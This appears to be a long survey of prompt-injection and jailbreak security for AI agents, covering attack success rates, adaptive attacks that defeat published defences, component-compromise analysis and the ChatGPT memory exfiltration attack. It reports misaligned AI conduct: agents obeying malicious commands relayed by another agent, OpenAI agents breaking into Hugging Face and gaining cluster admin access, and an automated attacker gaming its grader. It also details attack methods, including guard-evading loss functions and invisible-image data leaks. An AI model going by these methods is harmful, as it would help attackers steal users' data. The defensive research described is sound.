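Anthropic's later system cards give attack success rates for several kinds of agent. One test covers agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. It uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it runs, and allows 200 attempts at each attacker goal. The one-attempt rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the 200-attempt rate is the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds.

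Opus 5's result in the table comes from a different test, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, released in July. The test uses 1,130 attacks from a new Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers chose attacks that worked on several models. GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model. All the figures are for models set to reason at length before they answer. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate at one attempt.

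| Model and test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, graphical interface | 28.0% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% at 200 | 0% |
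| GPT-5.6 Sol, new competition attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, new competition attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, new competition attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

A model can have a lower attack success rate at one attempt and still be no safer against a persistent attacker. In the graphical interface, the single-attempt rate was 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and 28.0% for Opus 4.5, but Shade eventually achieved the same share of goals against both. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.6 by 46% at one attempt and by 27% at 200. These comparisons rest on few cases. The rates at 200 attempts correspond to 11 of 14 goals without safeguards and 8 of 14 with them, based on the number of scenarios in the version used for Opus 5, so a single goal would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

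The 0% attack success rates for Opus 4.6 in coding are evidence about one attacker on one set of tasks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 also had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts in an earlier version of the graphical-interface test, before Gray Swan supplied the stronger attacker that reached 78.6%. Anthropic later reported successful attacks in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 of 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use than in its graphical-interface test, where the scenarios are simple and the model always encounters the injection.

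For Opus 5, Anthropic separately reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the graphical interface, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. Applying the formula to the 0.54% average would have predicted successes in nine scenarios after 200 attempts at each. In coding, almost the same share of attempts succeeded, 0.56%, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. A user whose work resembles the one weak scenario in the graphical interface faces a much higher risk than the average suggests, and the interface's other users face a lower one.

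On the new competition attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and much higher for every other developer's model, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 30.4% and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with its rivals', although Gray Swan and government institutes helped build the test. The test may have put Claude at a disadvantage, because Claude ran without additional safeguards while the other models' public services may have included some. Anthropic warns against a direct comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because competition participants had attacked that model when they wrote the attacks.

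### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Running thousands of attempts costs money, so researchers have tried to predict the result from a smaller number. An early attempt was *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), named after an attack that keeps trying variations of a harmful request until one works or $N$ tries run out. If $R_N$ is the share of requests that succeed within $N$ tries, the results roughly followed a power law:

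$$-\log R_N = aN^{-b}.$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to the early part of the curve, using a tenth of the samples, and forecast the rest. Once most requests have succeeded, $-\log R_N$ is close to the share that have not. Under the power law, each tenfold increase in $N$ then cuts that share by the same factor. If every request had the same success probability, the share would shrink much faster, exponentially in $N$. For GPT-4o, the attack seemed to do slightly better than the power law predicted.

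The beta-binomial model may explain a power law, because under it the share of requests that have not succeeded after $N$ attempts falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$ when $N$ is large. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this model to forecast the success rate at a thousand attempts from results at a hundred. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution could not describe its jailbreak results. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while many never succeeded in 100 tries. Fitting these results required adding a group with a success probability of exactly zero, as in the two-group example for Opus 4.5.

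*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that there is a clean power law, and replaces the beta distribution with a log-normal one. It also varies the number of wordings of a request separately from the number of responses drawn for each wording, and finds that the success rate grows with them at different speeds. A hundred reruns of one attack are therefore not equivalent to a hundred different attacks. Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to faster, exponential growth at large $N$. *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this may come from the limited size of the datasets. A finite dataset contains one hardest request, and once that is the only request that has not yet succeeded, its fixed success probability determines the rest of the curve.

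All of this work concerns jailbreaks of chat models, but the difficulty applies to agents as well. A beta distribution predicts that attacks will eventually succeed in every scenario, while a group of scenarios with zero success probability limits the success rate no matter how many attempts are made. A hundred attempts can't reliably distinguish a probability of zero from 1 in 10,000. If the 37 resistant scenarios in the two-group example each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the success rate at 100 attempts would be 63.4% instead of 63.0%. At 10,000 attempts it would be 86%.

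### How many attempts an attacker gets

The email assistant's attacker can send thousands of messages at almost no cost, so a success rate measured over 15 attempts understates the risk unless something stops the attacker sooner. Most developers publish too little for a reader to choose a more suitable number of attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, covering models that included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that only Anthropic's gave success rates over repeated attempts. From a single rate, a reader can at best calculate an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who doesn't learn between attempts.

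Detection can limit the number of attempts even when sending them is free. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get as many tries as its tests allow, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that every failed attempt has a probability $d$ of getting the attacker blocked for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}.$$

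If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the defender catches the attacker after 10% of failures, the attacker has a 2% chance of ever succeeding. If the defender catches only 1% of failures, the chance is about 17%. These figures assume that an attacker who is caught can't try again. Blocking an email address is much less effective, since the attacker can open another account.

Detection also helps less when one attack reaches many people at once. As Anthropic points out, a hidden instruction on a public web page can affect every agent that reads the page, and the attacker doesn't have to send anything to the victims. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey. If the agents are all doing the same task, the real number could be close to zero or far above 20, because agents may be especially resistant or especially vulnerable to the attack on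 that task.

An attacker can also practise on a copy of the email assistant, where the defender can't see the failed attempts. The copy may differ from the real assistant in its instructions, its guard or its stored notes, so some attacks that work on the copy will fail on the real assistant. Practising on a weaker model is less useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the 2026 competition, attacks that had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer practice attempts than the formula suggests.

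## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

Many of the tests described so far used attacks written before the defence existed. Real attackers usually start after a developer has released the defence, so they can study it, experiment and change their approach while it stays the same until the next update. In an adaptive evaluation, testers also start with the finished defence and adapt their attacks to it.

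An attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Attack programs find such alterations by following the *gradient*, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless as a guide, without removing the errors themselves. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attacks adapted to those seven defences got past all of them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen newer defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to tailor their attacks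 to each defence and can't rely on a standard program.

Much of the later research on language models ignored this advice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that developers mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs on small computing budgets. They consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

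### How an adaptive attack searches

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, runs them against the defended system, scores the results and uses the best candidates to guide the next proposals. The loop ends when a candidate works or the budget runs out.

Attack methods differ mainly in how they produce new candidate attacks. Gradient methods calculate which changes to the text would make the attacker's desired output more likely. They are less reliable on text than on images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it for candidates that score well. Search methods keep a pool of promising candidates and have a language model write variations on them. Human testers produce candidates by judgement and trial and error.

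The choice of attack method also depends on the attacker's access. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them. Search, reinforcement learning and human testing all work when the attacker receives only text.

Scoring prompt injection attempts is difficult because an attack either triggers the forbidden action or doesn't, so a long series of failures doesn't show which attempts came closer. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model grade failed attempts from 1 to 10. Such scores can mislead the search. In one experiment, the automated attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked every reported success by hand.

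Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from feedback. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both attacker and defender. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and can use its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scores. The defender starts every round afresh. Over 945 contests, the share that the attacker had won after one round was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. After 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. (Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract on the conference's website.)

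Extra attempts alone could explain much of this rise, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on three scenarios, with all attackers limited to 15 tries. Attackers who had access to their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those who didn't won none of 36. In another experiment, letting the defender remember earlier rounds reduced the attack success rate from 57% to 31% of contests. An email assistant that summarises each message separately would lack that protection.

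### Published defences under adaptive attack

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents built from two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They had white-box access to the agents and the defences, and used 100 test cases. Some of the defences were guards, so an attack had to persuade the agent and get past the guard with the same text. The search therefore minimised a combined loss:

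$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{detect}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is small when the agent is likely to take the attacker's action, $L_{\text{detect}}$ is small when the guard is likely to label the text harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. One trained guard flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

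Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the test cases against every defence. The original attacks had succeeded in only 9% of cases against the Llama agent even when it had no defence, mostly because those attacks were weak.

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 better-known defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an instruction that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
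- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are guards.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent again with a different task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

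Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results. Their AgentDojo tests used 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. They tested the other four defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

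| Defence | Type | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | prompting | other benchmark | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | other benchmark | 100% |
| StruQ | training | other benchmark | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | guard | 15% | 90% |
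| PromptGuard | guard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | guard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | guard | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | secret knowledge | other benchmark | 100% |
| MELON | secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Several of these defences hardly helped Gemini even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 28%. With Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, the rate was 1%, but it was only 5% without Spotlighting. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, even without any defence, but the adaptive search still succeeded in 75% of cases.

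Adaptive attacks also succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini than in the headline figures. With a defence in place, their success rate ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would raise these rates. PIGuard, the defence that resisted attacks best on Gemini, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

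The result from Nasr and colleagues applies only to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. They left out designs that set the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would be guaranteed to fail against such designs in most of the chosen scenarios.

### What human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent work but didn't know whether a defence was running. Every challenge had at least one successful participant.

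Both the competition and the automated search have results for 29 of the scenarios. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

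Individual submissions seldom worked. In the challenge with MELON and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before answering, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. In an average-case evaluation, MELON would have appeared to stop 96% of the attacks that succeeded without it, but people still found some that worked. The average is also unreliable here, because the success rate per submission went up with some other defences, which may have had more to do with who took part than with the defence.

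### Developers who attack their own models

Google DeepMind runs adaptive attacks against its Gemini models during development. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider an attacker who writes one message to steal private data from many users. The attacker doesn't know the data or exactly what each user will ask, so the aim is to find

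$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\,[\,A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\,],$$

where $x$ is the attacker's message, $u$ the user's request, $d$ the private data and $M$ the model. $A$ is 1 if the model's output is a tool call that sends $d$ to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the worst case over messages and the average over users. An attacker who sends the same email to everyone cares about exactly this quantity.

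The testers developed messages on some invented conversations and measured their success on others. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, they found a message that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations in every setting they tried. Producing a highly successful message cost less than $10.

Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks of this kind. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 had succeeded 92% of the time on that model and succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the testers developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best message worked in 53.6% of conversations in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without the new attacks they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it is. The 18% figure covers a wider set of tools than the two scenarios do, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure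 precisely how much adapting helped. All the figures are for the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

Shi and colleagues found one combination that did much better. When they followed the untrusted text with an instruction not to reveal the user's private information, the calendar rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The instruction could also stop the assistant from sharing information that the user wants shared.

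OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking language model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for making the defenders fail, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting while completing their tasks. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the test environment from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of people or attempts behind the 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, by contrast, the humans as a group beat the search, which shows that whether human or automated attackers do better depends on the automated attacker's training and on how many people take part.

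OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against it. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist it. GPT-Red can still revise its attacks in response to the new model's replies, but retraining it against GPT-5.6 Sol would be a harder test. The 0.05% figure also covers only GPT-Red's attacks. The Gray Swan attacks described earlier, which are of a different kind, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol much more often.

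### What a success or a failure proves

Let $T$ be the set of attacks the testers tried, all within the threat model. The worst-case harm $W$ is at least as large as the worst harm they caused:

$$\max_{a \in T} H(S,a) \le W.$$

A confirmed successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, and further testing can raise that bound but not lower it. If every attack fails, the lower bound is zero, and the search gives no upper bound.

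The Gemini results show how misleading a failed search can be. In the calendar scenario, Shi and colleagues ran three attack methods against the same version of Gemini 2.5. The first, which adds random fragments of text and keeps those that help, had a success rate of 0%. The second, in which another model suggests improvements, reached 59.6%, and the third, a branching search, reached 94.6%. A tester who used only the first method would have reported that the defence worked perfectly.

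Adapting an attack to a defence can make it less effective. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than those developed against the undefended one. They suspect that the defence made the scores less useful for guiding the search but didn't remove the weakness, just as the image defences of 2018 had made gradients less useful. Testers should therefore try both kinds of attack and report whichever does better.

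When capable testers search for a successful attack and don't find one, that can be evidence that attacks are less likely to succeed, as in Kaur's account of expert campaigns, but it doesn't bound the worst case.

### Certified bounds

An upper bound needs a proof. *Randomized smoothing* provides one for classifiers and a narrow class of changes. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common label has probability $p_A$, which is more than one half. Then no change to the image can alter the returned label if its size is less than

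$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Size here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change moves the centre of the noise only slightly. Most of the noisy copies that could come from the original image could also come from the altered one, so the probability of each label can't change much. For pixel values between 0 and 1, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The bound covers every change smaller than $R$, including changes made by attacks not yet invented.

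The defender estimates $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Random sampling can support a worst-case claim here because the defender draws the noise and the attacker can't choose it.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.4 of one step on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is too large a change to be covered. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the certified changes are typically smaller than changes people can't notice, and that the method takes a lot of computation. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which defeats certified defences by making changes that are too large for the certificate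 to cover but hard for a person to notice. The attack fools the classifier without making the certificate's mathematics wrong. A certificate also doesn't show that the original label was right.

Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees for language models reached only small models in toy settings. Existing certificates for text typically assume that the attacker can change or add only a few words. The email assistant's attacker writes the whole message, so the attack does not have to stay close to a harmless original. A useful upper bound for the assistant therefore has to come from something other than the language model's resistance to small changes.

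### Whether the testers are stronger than real attackers

A common objection to adaptive tests is that they give the attacker too many advantages. Zhan and colleagues had the weights of every model involved. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each guard's confidence score and assumed ample computing power. Shi and colleagues assumed that nobody limits or monitors the attacker's queries and that the agent always retrieves the malicious message. The same concern arose in image research, where *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined whether defences that fail against white-box attackers might still work against weaker ones. If they do, a developer who discards every defence that fails an adaptive test may lose some useful protection.

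The results give this objection only limited support. The search that defeated most defences on AgentDojo used no weights or gradients, and the human participants didn't know which defence they faced. Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret would have made the attack less successful but would not have stopped it.

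The search also needed only modest computation. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, it took a median of 13 queries to find its first successful attack, counting only the scenarios where it found one. With a defence added, the median was between 14 and 46. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

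Attackers with only ordinary access also succeed against recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models through their standard interface, using a freely available language model to write the jailbreaks. A branching search succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in under 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested with them. Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judging models classified it as one, and no human expert took part.

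Attackers do have more trouble when they can't practise on the model they are targeting. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in 12% on a different one. An attacker with a good copy of the target has less trouble. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated version to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

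A threat model can take the attacker's resources into account directly. Let $A_B$ be the attacks that someone with budget $B$ could find. The relevant worst case is then

$$W_B = \max_{a \in A_B} H(S,a),$$

which can only stay the same or rise as the budget grows. Testers can estimate a lower bound on it by reporting the success rate at several budgets and levels of access. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $10 to $10,000 may be enough to protect a mailbox with little of value in it. The same increase offers less protection when one message works on thousands of users, because the attacker pays the cost of finding it only once.

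## Assuming that each component in turn is compromised

An analyst can assume that an attack on a learned component has succeeded and ask how much damage follows, instead of testing whether the component resists attack. This damage, $W_i$, depends mainly on what each component can send and to which others. The analyst can read much of that from the design, without predicting how a neural network will react to an email it has never seen.

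### The procedure

1. List the components and the data that passes between them.
2. Mark who can influence each component, directly or through another one.
3. Replace one component's output with whatever the attacker wants.
4. Trace which actions and data the attacker can now reach.
5. Record the worst result.
6. Repeat for every other component, and then for pairs.
7. Find the smallest sets of components whose compromise defeats the security goal.

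The list of components is easy to get wrong. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) divides an agent into a model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails, which is a good start but omits people and shared services. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the weak point was the shared service for software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the service could make outside requests for agents that had no direct connection, and agents in separate sandboxes could pass messages through it. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An analyst who left the package service off the list would have found nothing wrong with the network rules.

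For larger systems, *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording components, calls and their effects in a single graph. In one of its examples, an add-on that supposedly reports the weather sends out local files, and the graph connects the add-on to the call that ran it and to the leak. With such a graph, step 4 becomes a search for everything a component can reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, calls this reach the component's "blast radius".

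Pairs of components matter because steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together. *AGATE* (2026) gives the examples of reading a file, editing a setting and forwarding a message. Each may be legitimate, and whether the combination is an attack depends on the order, the details and who authorised it.

The analyst also has to decide how the uncompromised components behave, because the design doesn't show what a language model will do with a hostile summary. One convention, which favours the defender, is to assume that every uncompromised component does its job. Under this assumption, a model doesn't follow instructions hidden in its input but treats factual claims there as true, and the user refuses to send mail to an unfamiliar address. The analysis then finds the smallest number of components that have to fail for an attack to succeed, and testers can measure how easily those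 components fail.

### The email assistant, one component at a time

Suppose that the email assistant's reading model can call the gateway to look up earlier messages in a thread, and that the gateway accepts any request from either model. The gateway's approval prompt shows the real recipient and the full text. The attacker isn't in the address book, which no component can edit. The screen displays only plain text.

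The attacker's goal is still to get private mail sent to an outside address. The table's entry for the user is based on an attacker who controls only the user's approvals, because one who could also write the user's requests would effectively control the account.

| Component | Who can influence it | Worst result if the attacker chooses its output | What still keeps private mail from the attacker |
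|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model | Anyone who can email the user | Searches the mailbox and sends private mail to any contact | The user's approval |
| Planning model | The user, and anyone whose text reaches a summary or a note | Does the same, and writes false notes for later sessions | The user's approval |
| Guard | Anyone who can email the user | Passes every attack, or blocks all the user's mail | Both models and the user's approval |
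| Memory | The planning model, and anyone who can influence it | Supplies false facts in every session, such as a new address for the accountant | The user's approval |
| Gateway | Its developers and suppliers | Sends the whole mailbox to the attacker | Nothing |
| User's approvals | Anyone who can make a message look routine | Approves every message the gateway holds | Both models and the memory, one of which has to fail first |

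The guard doesn't appear in the last column because a guard that correctly passes ordinary actions, such as forwarding an invoice to an accountant, will also pass a harmful action that looks the same.

Only the gateway can defeat the goal alone. Six components make 15 pairs, and the five that include the gateway add nothing new. Of the other ten, three defeat the goal: the user with the reading model, with the planning model or with the memory. Let $G$, $U$, $R$, $P$ and $M$ mean that the attacker controls the gateway, the user's approvals, the reading model, the planning model and the memory. Then

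$$\text{leak} = G \lor \bigl(U \land (R \lor P \lor M)\bigr).$$

The smallest defeating sets are therefore the gateway alone and those three pairs. Even an attacker who controls both models, the memory and the guard can't get mail to an outside address without the user's approval. The guard isn't in the formula, but it can still make an email less likely to take over a model, which lowers $p$ but doesn't change the worst case.

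If the user is careless, an attacker who compromises the planning model can take the whole mailbox, while one who compromises the memory gets only what the user asks to send to the contact whose address is false.

The six-part list still doesn't show one attack route. A compromised planning model could send the invoices to a colleague in the address book, with a request in the user's name to forward them to "our new auditor" at the attacker's address. The gateway would send this immediately, without the user seeing it. The address book may be a weakness too. If the mail service automatically adds everyone the user writes to, the attacker only needs the user to approve one harmless reply. After that, the gateway treats the attacker as a contact and no longer holds messages to that address.

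### Taking the tools away from the reading model

Suppose the developer now changes the gateway to accept requests only from the planning model. The reading model can then only write summaries.

| Attacker controls | Reading model can call tools | Reading model can only write summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model | Sends private mail to any contact | Writes false summaries |
| Reading model and user's approvals | Sends the whole mailbox to the attacker | Diverts mail that the user asks to send, by giving a false address for a contact |

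In the first table, the reading model's row changes most. The user's row changes slightly, because a compromised reading model can no longer propose a message itself. The other four rows stay the same, and so does the formula, because one diverted invoice still counts as a leak. Less mail is at risk, but a harm score of 0 or 1 doesn't capture that improvement.

False summaries remain a problem because the planning model has to use them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an agent that mistakes data for a command from one whose judgement the data has distorted. An agent can resist every hidden command and still make the decision the attacker wants. This can happen even if the reading model isn't compromised. If an email falsely claims to come from the accountant and gives a new address, an accurate summary will repeat the false claim.

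The change achieves less if the planning model obeys orders in a summary. One email could then take over both models. The reading model would copy the attacker's order into its summary, and the planning model would follow it by searching the mailbox and proposing the message.

### Models that obey another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models treat an instruction differently when it comes from another agent. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them run a disguised program that hands the attacker control of the machine. They tested 18 models from mid-2025 in three situations:

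- The user gave the instruction directly, and 17 models ran the program.
- The instruction was in white text on a white background, in a document the agent retrieved to answer an ordinary question. Fifteen models ran the program.
- One agent read the document but had no command line, and could ask a second agent that had one. All 18 models ran the program.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 refused the instruction when it was in the document, and Llama 4 also refused it when it came from the user. All three followed it when it came from another agent. In the attacks through a document, with or without a second agent, the user still got a correct answer to the original question.

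Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 trials succeeded, which is a low bar for failure. But the difference also shows up for single wordings of the attack. The most successful wording worked 78% of the time through a document and 100% of the time through another agent. The requests also differed slightly, because the first agent passed on only the command, without the urgent and manipulative language around it in the document. The request to the second agent therefore contained fewer signs of an attack. The models are more than a year old, and their standing instructions barely mentioned security.

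Limiting the tool helped in one case. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Attacks from the user and from a document still worked by adding a second command after the computer's address. The attack through another agent failed because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. That attack succeeded on all three models when the tool was `find`, a file-search program with an option to run other programs.

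In the email assistant, the planning model gets its summaries from another model, so a developer who tests it only with hostile emails learns little about how it handles a hostile summary. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers and found existing defences "weakly compositional", meaning that protecting each part doesn't reliably protect the whole. They list attacks that spread between agents and attacks that corrupt stored information as growing concerns.

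### The ChatGPT memory attack

A 2024 attack on ChatGPT combined a corrupted memory with a poorly protected route for sending data out. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature that February, which let ChatGPT carry facts from one conversation into the next, and extended it to most users in September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that untrusted emails, blog posts and documents could write to this memory. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a press report describing how he got ChatGPT to record that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat. ChatGPT then used these false details in later conversations.

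Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI. A month later he sent a second report with a working attack, described in Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024). The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to view a web link containing a malicious image. This planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and from then on its macOS app sent the attacker a copy of everything the victim typed and ChatGPT replied. The copying continued in new conversations because the instruction was still in the memory.

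The planted instruction made ChatGPT insert an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text. When the app tried to load the image, it sent that address, and the text in it, to the attacker's server.

OpenAI already knew about this kind of leak. Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* that in late 2023 OpenAI had introduced `url_safe`, a check that tells an app whether a link or image is safe to display. The macOS app leaked the data anyway. TechSpot reports that OpenAI issued a partial fix after the second report. The fix blocked this route for sending data out, but untrusted content could still write to the memory, so an attacker who found another route could use the same method again.

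The email assistant would have the same weakness if its screen loaded images. A compromised reading model, even without tools, could put the text of each message it summarised into an image address. The mail would reach the attacker without passing through the gateway or needing the user's approval.

### Eleven attacks and the case for distrusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, later revised) uses the memory attack and ten others to argue that the model belongs outside the trusted computing base, because defences inside the model keep failing. An operating system treats the programs it runs the same way and limits what each one can access. Using a second language model as the reference monitor doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can specify precisely which actions it will allow and then prove that it follows that specification.

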